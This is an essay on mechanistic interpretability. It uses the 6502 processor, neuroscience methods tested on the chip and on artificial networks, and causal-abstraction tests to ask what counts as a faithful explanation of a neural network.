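Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) take the opposite view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They hold that a network has exactly one "ur-explanation", an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They count another explanation as faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. An explanation that matches only the outputs has only behavioural faithfulness.

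The 6502 suggests that each side is right about something different. Descriptions of its adder as gates and as transistors are both true, so nobody has to choose between them. But when accounts disagree about how the adder handles carries, purpose doesn't determine which is correct. The chip has a ripple adder, so an account on which it uses lookahead is false, even though it gives all the right sums. The nesting of mechanisms shows that there can be several good levels, but not that each level has several good decompositions. Williams and colleagues can accept both lists of features if the longer one merely divides dogs into breeds, but two lists that cut across each other would be harder for them to accept.

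Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, advise researchers to treat the choice of level as a hypothesis to test. The researcher first states precisely what needs explaining, then checks the neighbouring levels. If one neuron seems to carry some information, the researcher can ask whether the other neurons carry it too. Neuroscientists studying the prefrontal cortex found that they could still read off details of a task after excluding every neuron that was individually selective for those details. If a pattern across many neurons seems important, the researcher can ask whether a few of them would be enough to explain the behaviour.

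Hu and colleagues then recommend looking for what stays the same when conditions change, and using the answer to reconsider the choice of level. In some networks, the algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size while different components carried it out, which favours describing the algorithm. Separate training runs of a sparse autoencoder can produce different individual features that occupy the same region of the space of possible activations. This is evidence against treating any one list of features as the network's true parts, though it does not settle whether the region is a natural division of the network.

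Applied to the chip, the same test gives a different level depending on what is being explained. Swapping one adder for the other leaves the score of 73 unchanged, so an explanation of that score can stop at the instructions. When the wire is broken, the swap changes the score, so the explanation has to go down at least as far as the carries.

Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, argue that language is often the right level for studying a language model. They regard prompting, which means giving the model text and examining its replies, as a behavioural science. They cite a finding that GPT-4 could decode a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet but had trouble encoding text with it. Marr would have recognised this as evidence about algorithms, since he thought that different algorithms fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. He used evidence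 of this kind to reject his own first account of how the brain combines the images from two eyes. But prompting can't distinguish between algorithms that succeed and fail on the same inputs, as the two adders do when nothing is broken.

### Marr's levels in a trained network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi place a network's matrix multiplications and the hardware that performs them at Marr's implementation level. They think researchers already have an essentially complete formal description of this level and are looking for the algorithm at the level above.

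He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) divide the levels differently. In their example, a language model completes a sentence with the correct form of the verb. The claim that the model can do this is at the computational level. The claim that it finds the subject, identifies it as singular or plural and chooses the verb to match is at the algorithmic level. The claim that a certain set of neurons encodes singular or plural is at the implementation level. They also place studies of network circuits, the sets of components that together carry out a task, at the implementation level. But Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, classifies research on network circuits as "algorithmic interpretability", so the level assigned to a discovery can depend on the author.

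On a strict reading of Marr, matrix multiplications and neurons of this kind do not belong at the hardware level, because they are not physical. The same weights give essentially the same results on different chips, and in principle on paper. The matrix multiplications would then be an algorithm that developers already know, and interpretability researchers would be looking for a second algorithm that the first one carries out. This arrangement is familiar in computing. Newell notes that programmers can build one language inside another, and many 6502 computers ran an interpreter, a machine-code program that carries out programs written in BASIC. A researcher with a network's weights is like someone who has the interpreter and all the bytes in memory, but no description of BASIC.

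Chalmers wants an account closer to Newell's knowledge level and Dennett's intentional stance, one that describes what an AI system treats as true and what it aims at. He argues that finding active concepts is not enough, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system representing either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Finding the whole proposition is not enough either, because a system might represent an earthquake as something that has happened or as something to bring about. For Dennett, ascribing beliefs and goals to a system succeeds if it predicts the system's behaviour. Chalmers hopes to also use the system's internal mechanisms, and eventually to keep a running log of its most relevant attitudes.

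He et al. observe that interpretability research has paid little attention to the computational level. In their own version of the cash register example, they state that the register adds but omit why. The reason is easy to supply for verbs, because the text that the model learned to predict follows the rules of grammar. For many of a network's other behaviors, nobody has specified the right output or why it is right, so it is hard to tell an error from a correct answer to a different problem.

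Another difficulty is that a network may have no intermediate level that people can describe. The engineers at MOS Technology designed the 6502's instruction set as a level. They wrote down what each instruction should do and made the circuits conform, so that programmers could ignore the overlap between one instruction and the next. Newell stresses that not every system has such levels, since an arbitrary electronic circuit has no description in terms of logic gates. Training adjusts a network's weights to improve its outputs, and usually nothing in the procedure requires the intermediate steps to form a describable level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that their project depends on a conjecture, the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", according to which people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. The programmers who discovered the 6502's undocumented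 instructions had a manual for the rest, but researchers who propose a set of operations for a network have no such list to start from and must also show that the network has a level at which those operations are real.

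## What neuroscience methods found in a fully known chip

Researchers studying a system they don't understand can test their methods on one that is already understood. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik got this idea from his high school mathematics teacher. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), he imagined a team of biologists trying to repair a broken transistor radio. The radio had about a hundred components, comparable to the number of molecules in a cell signalling pathway, and any engineer could explain how such a radio works.

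The biologists obtain a large supply of working radios, open them, sort the parts by shape and colour, and then remove parts one at a time. A lucky researcher takes out a wire and the music stops. The wire leads to a long extendable object, which the biologists name the Most Important Component. A graduate student then finds another object, made of graphite, and shows that the radio can play without the first one. Some radios seem to need the first object and others the second, until somebody discovers a switch that determines which one is needed. A reader who knows radios will guess that the objects are two aerials and that the switch selects the waveband, but the biologists never find this out. They could replace a visibly burnt part, but they would probably fail to repair a radio with several parts out of tune, because the fault would not show in the parts' appearance or connections.

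Lazebnik blames the biologists' language. They draw arrows between the things they have found, while engineers draw circuit diagrams with standard symbols and quantities. These diagrams let engineers recognise a familiar module, such as an amplifier, in an unfamiliar device. He says his own radio was still broken partly because he had lost its diagram.

In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) imagines neuroscientists studying a computer instead of a radio. One measures voltages across its circuit board. Others photograph the heat from each part and find that opening a file warms the disk, its controller, the memory and the processor together. By comparing 25 healthy computers with 25 that have broken disk controllers, they learn to diagnose the fault. A neurophysiologist lowers a fine electrode into the arithmetic circuits and finds a spot that responds to certain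 numbers. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers with hammer damage and finds that the display needs the video card to work. Their findings are correct and some are useful, but none of the researchers can explain how the machine computes anything. Brown concludes that neuroscience needs experiments that test particular mechanisms and a shared theory, like engineers' circuit theory, of how the brain's elements work together.

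### Six ways of observing the chip

Lazebnik and Brown invented their imaginary researchers' findings, but Jonas and Kording collected real data, using the simulator built from the 6502's netlist. The chip gave them ground truth, which is independent knowledge of how a system works that can be used to check an explanation. They treated three Atari games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, and its 3,510 switching transistors as its neurons. The simulator ran at about a thousandth of the real chip's speed and had no working joystick, so the chip only started the games up and nobody played them.

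The first method was wiring analysis, which neuroscientists apply to connectomes, or complete maps of a nervous system's connections. Jonas and Kording sorted the transistors around three registers into types, using a statistical model in which the chance of a connection between two transistors depends only on their types and the distance between them. One type held bits from one clock tick to the next. Two others served mostly as inverters, and another controlled the traffic between the registers and a shared set of wires. They had first published this result in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), where it counted as a success because computer architects would recognise the types. Three years later they called it "superficially impressive". Both judgements are reasonable, because the method found types that do different jobs, but the researchers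 needed the original schematics to learn what each type did, and a list of types doesn't show that a register holds a number.

A tuning curve plots how often a neuron fires against something in the outside world, such as the angle of a line on a screen. For the chip, Jonas and Kording counted each transistor's switch from off to on as a firing and plotted the rate against the brightness of the latest pixel in Space Invaders. They show five strongly tuned transistors, none of which is directly involved in setting the brightness. *Through a glass, darkly* (The Economist, 2017) notes that a separate chip in the Atari draws the picture. Jonas and Kording suspect that the stages of the game differed both in brightness and in what the processor was doing. The correlation would then be real, but a researcher would be wrong to call these "brightness transistors".

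They also looked for correlations among 64 transistors during the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders. Most pairs had little or no correlation, which suggests that the transistors act independently. Yet a model that assumes independence predicted very poorly how many of them switch together. Neurons show the same combination, and neuroscientists often hope to use it to learn how neurons interact.

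This combination can easily arise in the adder. When no carry comes in, a column's sum bit is *a* XOR *b*. If *a* and *b* are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, knowing one of them doesn't help predict the sum bit, so no two of the three bits are correlated. But together the bits take only four of the eight possible patterns: 000, 011, 101 and 110. These statistics are the same whichever bit is the output, so someone who had only the recordings could tell that the bits depend on one another, but not which two produce the third.

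Brain scanners and electrodes placed outside cells measure the average activity of a region. Jonas and Kording imitated these measurements by averaging the switching around several points on the chip while it started Donkey Kong. The results looked much like brain recordings, in that each region had its own rhythms and signal strength varied with frequency roughly according to a power law. Neuroscientists often take such a power law as strong evidence of self-organised criticality, in which a system keeps itself at the boundary between order and disorder. That is hard to believe of a chip that follows instructions in sequence. A program loop that repeats every thousand clock cycles will produce a rhythm wherever it makes transistors switch, whether or not any other part of the chip responds to that rhythm.

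The next method, Granger causality, uses such regional averages to find out which regions influence which. To test whether region *X* influences region *Y*, the researcher fits two equations that predict *Y* at time *t*:

*Y*ₜ = *a*₁*Y*ₜ₋₁ + … + *a*ₖ*Y*ₜ₋ₖ + error

*Y*ₜ = *a*₁*Y*ₜ₋₁ + … + *a*ₖ*Y*ₜ₋ₖ + *b*₁*X*ₜ₋₁ + … + *b*ₖ*X*ₜ₋ₖ + error

*X* "Granger-causes" *Y* if the past of *X* and *Y* together predicts *Y* clearly better than the past of *Y* alone. Jonas and Kording used 20 past steps and a version of the method that takes the other regions into account. They correctly found that the instruction decoder influences the status flags and that the registers influence the accumulator. But in Donkey Kong they also found a link between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall they missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. A shared cause may explain the false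 link. If both parts of the decoder respond to the same instruction code, one slightly after the other, the earlier response will help predict the later one without affecting it.

Only the last of the six methods used all 3,510 transistors at once. It looks for a few underlying signals whose weighted sums approximately reproduce every transistor's activity. In symbols, *X* ≈ *WH*, where *X* is the activity of all the transistors over 100,000 time steps, *H* contains the underlying signals, and *W* contains each transistor's weights. Neither *W* nor *H* contains negative numbers. The researchers chose six signals because that number gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals they knew to be important in the chip. One of the six closely followed the clock, another followed the clock's opposite phase, and a third followed the wire that indicates whether the processor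 is reading or writing memory.

These discoveries are true, and they are the best results from any of the six methods. But a reader learns very little about this chip from them, because any processor with a clock and a memory would give similar results. The researchers could also name the signals only because they already had a list of 25 candidates, which nobody has for a brain.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

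Jonas and Kording also intervened on the chip, which helps show whether the six methods failed because they rely on observation. Neuroscientists learn about a brain region by studying what an animal or a patient can no longer do after damage to it, called a lesion. The simulator let Jonas and Kording damage each transistor separately, by forcing it on permanently, and check whether each game still got far enough to draw its first frame.

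| Games that the lesion stopped | Transistors |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors in the study, so at least one count must be slightly wrong. The difference is too small to affect the conclusions.

The 186 transistors that stopped only one game attracted the most attention, because some look like Donkey Kong transistors or Space Invaders transistors. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading". They accept the experimental result, since anyone who forced the same transistor on in the same simulator would see Donkey Kong fail and the other two games start, but they reject the inference from this causal fact to a claim about function. An explanation of how the chip runs Donkey Kong relies on its transistors only for small steps in operations such as addition, so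 performing those steps is their function in Cummins's sense. They perform the same steps for any program that needs them. A blog essay quoted in Improbable Research's *How well scientists understand how to figure out how the brain works…* (2016) is aptly titled "False functional inference".

The broken carry wire from the earlier examples shows how the mistake happens. Suppose the carry into the 16s column always reads 0. A game that adds 27 to 45 while starting up gets 56 instead of 72, but one that adds 20 to 40 still gets 60, because that sum doesn't need the carry. If the wrong number crashes the first game, a lesion study will classify the wire as specific to that game. This classification gives no reason to expect trouble in a third game that adds 9 to 9, but someone who knows that the wire takes a carry from the 8s column to the 16s column can predict that the third game will get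 2 instead of 18.

The transistors in the other rows are just as easy to misread. A transistor counts as specific to Donkey Kong only because the other two games could start without it, and a fourth game might need it too. The 1,565 transistors whose lesions were harmless may still have a function, since a part that the chip uses only in decimal mode might not affect a game that starts up in binary. The 1,560 transistors that every game needed presumably include parts of the clock, the decoder and much else, which the experiment can't distinguish.

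The results also depend on the kind of damage. Jonas and Kording describe their experiment as removing transistors, but a transistor that is always on behaves differently from one that is missing. In a NOR gate, either of two transistors can pull the output down to 0, so forcing one on fixes the output at 0, while removing it leaves a gate that still responds to the other input. In a NAND gate, forcing one transistor on leaves the gate responding to its other input, while removing it fixes the output at 1. Removing transistors would probably have changed the list for each game.

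### What would have counted as an answer

Jonas and Kording judged the methods against the explanation that electrical engineering students learn, which runs from the instruction cycle down through the adder and its gates to the transistors. At each step, an engineer knows how a module's outputs depend on its inputs, and often knows several other ways to build a module that does the same job. Jonas and Kording hoped the methods would at least lead towards this hierarchy, but concluded that the methods did not.

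They also suggest changes that would have helped, such as controlling the code that the processor runs. If the processor only added numbers, a lesion would affect only addition, and the researcher could choose the numbers. With the carry wire broken, the answer would be 16 too low whenever the lower halves of the two bytes added up to 16 or more, and correct otherwise. A few dozen sums would make the wire's function fairly obvious, whereas a researcher could watch games crash indefinitely without discovering it.

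Another suggestion is a better theory. Jonas and Kording point out that a researcher who knew the chip contained adders could have looked for them. Engineers do search chips this way. *SoK* (2026), a survey of two decades of hardware reverse engineering, lists work by Pramod Subramanyan and colleagues that combines structural and functional analysis of digital circuits. Engineers have a great advantage in this search because chip designers reuse many existing modules, which experts can recognise. *Reverse Engineering the Fly Brain Using FlyCircuit Database* (2024) makes this point and adds that little is known about the modules of a fly's brain. The paper therefore groups neurons by similarity and arrives at 17 potential modules, a method closer to the wiring analysis than to a search for adders.

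Jonas and Kording also want methods for explicitly detecting hierarchy or comparing several processors. A comparison might have been especially informative, because two chips with the same instruction set but different adders would differ in their wiring and rhythms. Whatever stayed the same in both would be a good candidate for the functional account.

### Was it a fair test?

Neuroscientists disagreed about the study before it was published. Jonas presented it at a workshop in 2015. By his account in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, some people told him they had had the same idea ten years earlier, and others said he was attacking a straw man.

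The most common complaint is that a brain is very different from a chip. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute told Science News that the comparison was "provocative, but misleading". Brains vary in their responses, have backup circuits and rewire themselves as they learn, and evolution has specialised them for particular tasks. Gaël Varoquaux, a machine learning researcher, said in *Through a glass, darkly* that the 6502 handles information sequentially while a brain does many things at once. He added that neuroscience has worked out parts of the visual system reasonably well, which Jonas accepted. Jonas and Kording reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to study. It is deterministic, it has only one type of transistor, and an experimenter can record or change anything in the simulation. A brain's backup circuits make lesion studies harder because they can hide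 the effect of damage to an important part.

Sejnowski's point about learning is harder to answer. Donkey Kong and Space Invaders are different programs running on the same chip, so there was never much chance of finding transistors devoted to one game. In a brain, he says, "the software is the hardware". Experience changes the connections, so a region could become specialised for one task, and a lesion there could reveal it. This is a good reason not to apply the result about game-specific transistors directly to brains. But it doesn't explain why the methods failed to find the adder, which is part of the hardware and has the same function in every program.

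The choice of task is also open to criticism, because drawing a first frame is a very crude measure of behaviour and requires a large part of the chip to work. Jonas and Kording admit that lesions would have been more informative if they had isolated a single function. They defend the games by arguing that neuroscientists have the same difficulty, since even a simple laboratory task involves attention, perception and many other processes. That is a fair defence of the comparison with neuroscience, but it means the study can't show how well lesions would work with a better task. The example of the carry wire suggests that lesions would work much better.

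A deeper worry is that the researchers decided in advance what the right answer was. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that people who know the answer can credit a method with a discovery that their knowledge partly guided them towards. Prior knowledge may have helped with the clock signal, but it can't explain why the methods missed the adder, which it should have made easier to find. Lindsay also warns that simple, well-understood test systems favour the kinds of explanation that researchers already expect. Perhaps the methods found a correct description of the chip that engineers happen not to use.

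The list of 1,560 transistors is a good answer to the question of which parts the chip needs to start any of these games, and a manufacturer testing chips might want to know that. The engineers' account is also incomplete, since it gave no meaning to 105 of the 256 instruction codes, but it applies to more cases. Someone who understands the adder can predict the result of any sum in any program, including programs that nobody has written yet. The lesion results apply only to three games, and the tuning curves to only one. That is a reason to prefer the engineers' account, even for someone with no training in engineering.

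Finally, the methods may have failed because the researchers used them naively. Jonas and Kording say they were checking "the naïve use" of standard tools. Washburn, in *Classic Video Game System Used to Improve Understanding of the Brain*, an article from Kording's institute, acknowledges that they did not try every method in neuroscience. So the study shows that several popular methods can produce orderly, brain-like results from a system while missing how it works, not that no method could work. A neuroscientist who gets such results from a brain therefore can't take them as a sign of success.

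### The same methods on artificial networks

Lindsay proposes artificial neural networks as a better testing ground. Like brains, they learn their connections and process information in parallel, and each unit responds to a weighted sum of its inputs. Researchers can also record and change everything in them, as with the simulated chip. But some methods don't transfer easily. Most networks have no rhythms or random variation between trials, so the chip remains the better place to test the regional averages.

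Nobody knows in advance how a trained network works, which Lindsay considers an advantage because a method can then reveal something unexpected. Without ground truth, she suggests grading each method by how far its results lead:

1. The method gives no result, or one that nobody can interpret.
2. It gives some intuition, but nothing precise enough to act on.
3. It suggests a specific new experiment.
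4. It suggests an experiment, and the experiment confirms the prediction.

Lindsay's example is a network that identifies handwritten digits in noisy images. An analysis might separate its activity into patterns that vary with the digit and patterns that vary with the noise. If the separation is clean, the method reaches the third grade. If removing the noise patterns then makes the network better at identifying digits, the method reaches the fourth. Lindsay wants researchers to choose the methods and networks beforehand and publish every outcome, because otherwise failures would go unreported.

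Lindsay cites several studies in which strongly tuned units mattered far less to a network's performance than neuroscientists would have expected. In some cases, strong tuning went with worse performance. Tuning can therefore be a poor guide to a unit's importance in networks as well as in chips like the 6502, where five transistors were tuned.

*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) examined lesions, partly in response to the study of the 6502. The researchers evolved a small network that played Space Invaders by turning 12 numbers describing the screen into one of six actions. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people. Unit 0 seemed unimportant when they silenced the units one at a time, but when they cut the connections one at a time, the most damaging loss was unit 0's connection to itself. Removing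 that one connection therefore did more harm than removing the unit with all its connections.

The explanation involves one other connection. Unit 0 stands for "no action", and its connection to itself keeps it quiet. Without that self-connection, an input from another unit overexcites it and the player stops moving. In simplified form, the four possible cases are:

| Self-connection | Input to unit 0 | Result |
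| --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | Intact | Plays |
| Cut | Intact | Freezes |
| Intact | Cut | Plays |
| Cut | Cut | Plays |

Single lesions produce only the first three cases, in which the input appears irrelevant. Fakhar and Hilgetag instead used the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages a part's contribution over every possible order of adding the parts. Suppose playing counts as 1 and freezing as 0. Adding the self-connection first leaves the result at 1, and adding it after the input raises the result from 0 to 1, so its average contribution is ½. Adding the input first lowers the result from 1 to 0, and adding it second changes nothing, so its average is −½. In the real network, too, the self-connection had a high positive value and the input a large negative one.

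Lesioning parts in combination is a clear improvement on lesioning them one at a time, but it takes many more lesions. The number of combinations doubles with each additional part, so Fakhar and Hilgetag had to use a sample of them. On the 6502, even testing every pair of transistors would take more than six million lesions per game. Fakhar and Hilgetag also point out that a Shapley value measures how much a part contributes but doesn't reveal what it computes. They learned that second thing by examining the activity of the few units they had picked out using Shapley values, and by knowing which action each output unit stood for. Combined lesions on the chip might correct some mistakes about which transistors matter, but somebody would still have to work out that those transistors perform addition.

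Neuroscientists often support a model of a brain region by showing that it reproduces recordings from real neurons. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) tested this practice by putting artificial networks of known design in the brain's place and checking whether the usual comparisons identified the right design. The comparisons' success varied considerably, depending partly on which images were shown to the networks. Lindsay has since restated her proposal with the computer scientist David Bau in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*.

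Such tests depend on which predictions the researcher checks. The claim that a certain transistor is for Donkey Kong would reach the top of Lindsay's scale, because it suggests an experiment (forcing the transistor on in all three games) that would come out as predicted. We can tell the claim is still false because the chip is fully known. With a network, a researcher would have to think of a prediction on which the true and false accounts differ, such as what the same lesion will do to a game outside the original study.

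## Testing a functional account by intervening on the parts

Suppose three engineers watch the 6502 add 45 and 27. One thinks it passes carries from column to column, another that it uses carry-lookahead, and the third that it looks up each answer in a stored table. All three accounts predict the right answer to every sum, so they all have behavioural faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness also requires an account to describe the intermediate steps correctly, which correct sums alone cannot establish.

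According to the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causal explanation, explaining an event means identifying what made a difference to it, so a good explanation answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) applies this idea to computation. The three engineers agree about what the chip would do with a bonus of 28 instead of 27, but they disagree about what it would do if the two numbers stayed the same and the carry into the 16s column were 0. The chip never gets into that state by itself, so somebody has to set the carry to 0 to find out.

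### Swapping a carry

Treat each byte as an upper and a lower half, so that *a* = 16*m* + *r* and *b* = 16*n* + *s*. For 45, *m* is 2 and *r* is 13. For 27, *n* is 1 and *s* is 11. If no carry comes in from outside, the first engineer's account is

*K* = 1 if *r* + *s* is at least 16, and 0 otherwise

*L* = (*r* + *s*) mod 16

*U* = (*m* + *n* + *K*) mod 16

answer = 16*U* + *L*

where "mod 16" means the remainder after division by 16. For 45 + 27, *K* is 1, *L* is 8 and *U* is 4, which gives 72.

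In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs the system on one input while holding a variable at the value it had on another input. Here, the researcher adds 45 and 27 while holding *K*, the carry into the 16s column, at its value from 32 + 2. That value is 0, because the lower halves of 32 and 2 add up to 2. By the formulas, *U* then falls to 3 and the answer is 56, which is 16 less than the correct sum of 72.

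The gates give the same result. The four columns on the right still produce 1000. The 16s column receives 0, 1 and a carry of 0, so its sum is 1 and it passes on no carry. The 32s column receives 1, 0 and 0, so its sum is also 1, and the last two columns give 0. The eight bits are 00111000, which is 56.

| Account | 45 + 27 | 45 + 27 with the carry from 32 + 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carries pass from column to column | 72 | 56 |
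| Lookahead | 72 | 88 |
| Stored table | 72 | 72 |
| What the gates do | 72 | 56 |

The first two accounts predict the same answers here as for the broken carry wire described earlier. If the chip used a stored table, the wire would not affect the answer. Both rival accounts correctly predict every ordinary sum but not the result of the first swap.

Swapping in the carry from another sum can supply a carry that was missing, which breaking the wire cannot do. Putting the carry from 45 + 27 into 32 + 2 should turn 34 into 50, and it does. Putting the carry from 9 + 9 into 45 + 27 should change nothing, since both carries are 1. Unlike forcing a transistor permanently on, a swap gives the wire only values that it takes in ordinary sums. There are two such values, so 262,144 runs are enough to try both with every possible input.

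### Matching a simple model to a detailed one

Geiger and colleagues state the general test in terms of causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that computes its value from other variables. Running the model means computing every variable's value, starting from the inputs. An intervention replaces a variable's rule, usually with a fixed value. The four formulas are a causal model with a few variables, and the gates are one with many.

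To compare the two, a researcher needs an alignment map, a rule that says which states of the detailed system count as which values in the simpler model. Here the map reads *K* off the carry wire into the 16s column, *L* off the four lower sum bits and *U* off the four upper ones. Call the map τ, and let ω pair each intervention *i* on the detailed system *D* with an intervention on the simple model *S*. Then *S* is a causal abstraction of *D* if, for every intervention that ω covers,

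τ(Run(*D* with *i*)) = Run(*S* with ω(*i*))

On the left, the researcher intervenes on the gates, lets them run and translates the result into numbers. On the right, the researcher makes the matching change to the formulas and calculates the answer. In the carry swap, both sides come to 56. The map can omit parts of the system. This one omits the carries inside each half, which is why the formulas are simpler than the circuit.

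A variable can also correspond to several parts at once. Psychologists have given people and animals a task with two pairs of objects, where the right answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm is to compare the objects within each pair and then compare the two results. Geiger and colleagues describe a small hand-built network in which one neuron is active when the first number in a pair is larger, and another when the second is larger. Neither neuron stands for "same" on its own, but an alignment map can define "same" as the two neurons having equal activations, which happens only when both are 0.

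When Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on this task, they could not find groups of neurons that behaved like the results of the two comparisons. They succeeded after rotating the axes they used to describe a layer. If two neurons have activations *x* and *y*, a researcher can describe the same state by *u* = (*x* + *y*)/√2 and *v* = (*x* − *y*)/√2, swap only *u*, and convert back to *x* and *y*. The rotation doesn't change the network, but the swap now acts on a pattern across both neurons instead of on one of them.

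### What counts as a 1

The result of any such test depends on the alignment map. Consider a gate whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high:

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

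The third column describes an AND gate and the fourth an OR gate. Both accounts will correctly predict the result of every possible intervention, because changing the labels changes the prediction and the reading of the result in the same way. We can't choose between them by experimenting on the gate alone, and we don't need to, since they describe the same behaviour under two conventions.

Some functional claims remain true when the voltages are relabelled. If high voltage means 0 instead of 1 on every wire of the adder, the voltages that stood for 45, 27 and no carry now stand for 210, 228 and a carry of 1. These add up to 439, which is 183 with a carry out, and the voltages that stood for 72 now stand for 183. The circuit is an adder under both conventions, though it computes a different sum. A correct map of the 6502 may even have to change conventions from one column to the next, because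 alternate columns of its adder appear to pass on the carry inverted.

This freedom does little harm as long as the researcher fixes a simple map in advance and uses it for every run. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that without such limits, if implementing a computation only requires a mapping from an object's successive states to the computation's successive states, almost any object implements almost any computation. The program that updates the score has four instructions, which leave 45, 45, 72 and 72 in the accumulator. A rock on the programmer's desk also passes through four different physical states in that time, since its atoms never stop moving. Someone could label the first state "45 loaded", the second "carry flag cleared" and so on, and claim that the rock has run the program.

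Chalmers replied in 1996 that a mapping between whole states is not enough. As Geiger and colleagues describe his view, a computation's state must have components, each component must correspond to its own part of the physical system, and those parts must affect one another as the computation's rules require. The rock fails this condition because no part of it holds the bonus, so nobody can change the bonus from 27 to 28 and check that the rock ends in the state for 73. Causal abstraction makes Chalmers's condition more precise and seems to rule out rocks.

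### Any algorithm in any network

It does not settle the matter for neural networks. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered alignment maps that first re-describe each layer by a reversible function and then read the algorithm's variables off the new description. The rotation above is one such function. They asked what happens if the researcher may use any reversible function, however complicated, and proved a theorem with five assumptions:

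1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. It is possible to assign each of the algorithm's variables to a neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
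5. The network gives the right answers.

Given these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task has an alignment map under which it passes every interchange intervention on the network. The assumptions are fairly mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost certainly holds for a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, when its weights are random and its arithmetic is exact.

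The proof relies on the map's complexity. Since each layer preserves the whole input, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's intermediate value at that point, and store it in its own coordinate. After the researcher swaps this coordinate, the map's inverse turns the result into activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The network therefore need not carry out any step of the algorithm, because the map can carry out all of them. With no limit on the map, a perfect score shows only that the network's answers are right, so the test measures behavioural rather than explanatory faithfulness.

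The theorem shows that such maps exist, but not that anyone could find them, so Sutter and colleagues trained some using a second network that is reversible by design. In one task, a language model is given a sentence in which Juana and Kristi found a mango and Kristi gave it to somebody, and it should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm records in one intermediate variable whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. Swapping in the variable's value from a sentence in which the first person named is the giver should change the answer to "Kristi". The researchers measured interchange accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the language model's output matches the algorithm's.

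They tested Pythia models, a family of language models with published weights from many stages of training. With non-linear maps, interchange accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights. These models can't do the task, so the experiment goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network answers correctly. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the algorithm could be "found" in them as well.

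The maps had worked on new sentences with names from their training, but when the researchers tested them on new names in a further experiment, interchange accuracy was low. A map that depends on particular names has probably memorised something about them, whereas the proposed algorithm works for any two people.

### Why linear maps are harder to abuse

Most researchers avoid the theorem by allowing only linear maps, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. The proof relies on a map that can send each pattern of activations wherever the algorithm requires, and a linear map lacks that freedom. In a layer of 16 neurons, choosing where to send 16 linearly independent patterns determines where all the others go.

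A layer with two neurons shows the limit of linear maps. Suppose that one neuron holds a bit *a*, the other holds a bit *b*, and the network has not yet compared them. The activations are (0, 0) or (1, 1) when the bits are the same, and (0, 1) or (1, 0) when they differ. Both pairs of points have the same midpoint, (½, ½). A linear map always sends midpoints to midpoints, so it can't put the two pairs on opposite sides of a line. A non-linear map can easily separate the pairs by making the comparison itself. If a linear map separates "same" from "different" in a later layer, that is some evidence that the network has made the comparison by then.

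The Pythia results fit this reasoning. In the largest model tested, a linear map's interchange accuracy rose roughly as the model got better at the task, and came close to perfect only after full training. In some cases, interchange accuracy was still higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that even a linear map can contribute part of the answer.

Allowing only linear maps is safe only if networks store information linearly, and some do not. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks stored each symbol's identity as a direction and its position in the sequence as a magnitude, so the same direction could hold a symbol at several positions. A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss such a variable, but allowing any map can lead them to find variables that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues refer to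 this dilemma in their paper's title and offer no general way out of it.

Geiger and colleagues respond by distinguishing implementation from explanation. They describe a circuit for the task with two pairs of objects in which one gate compares the first pair and another computes the final answer directly from all four objects. No gate compares the second pair, but the first comparison and the final answer together determine whether it matches, so the circuit can be re-described as an implementation of the obvious algorithm. The interventions are then peculiar, because setting the first comparison to "same" requires fixing one gate's output and rewiring the other gate to compare only the second pair.

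They accept that this circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because a researcher can use the re-description to control the circuit. They also accept that every network in Sutter's theorem implements every suitable algorithm in that sense. But such a claim may explain very little, because people usually want an explanation to cover inputs that nobody has tried. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by making two general comparisons, the child should also be able to solve it with arrows pointing up and down. An alignment map that works only for familiar names doesn't support this kind of prediction.

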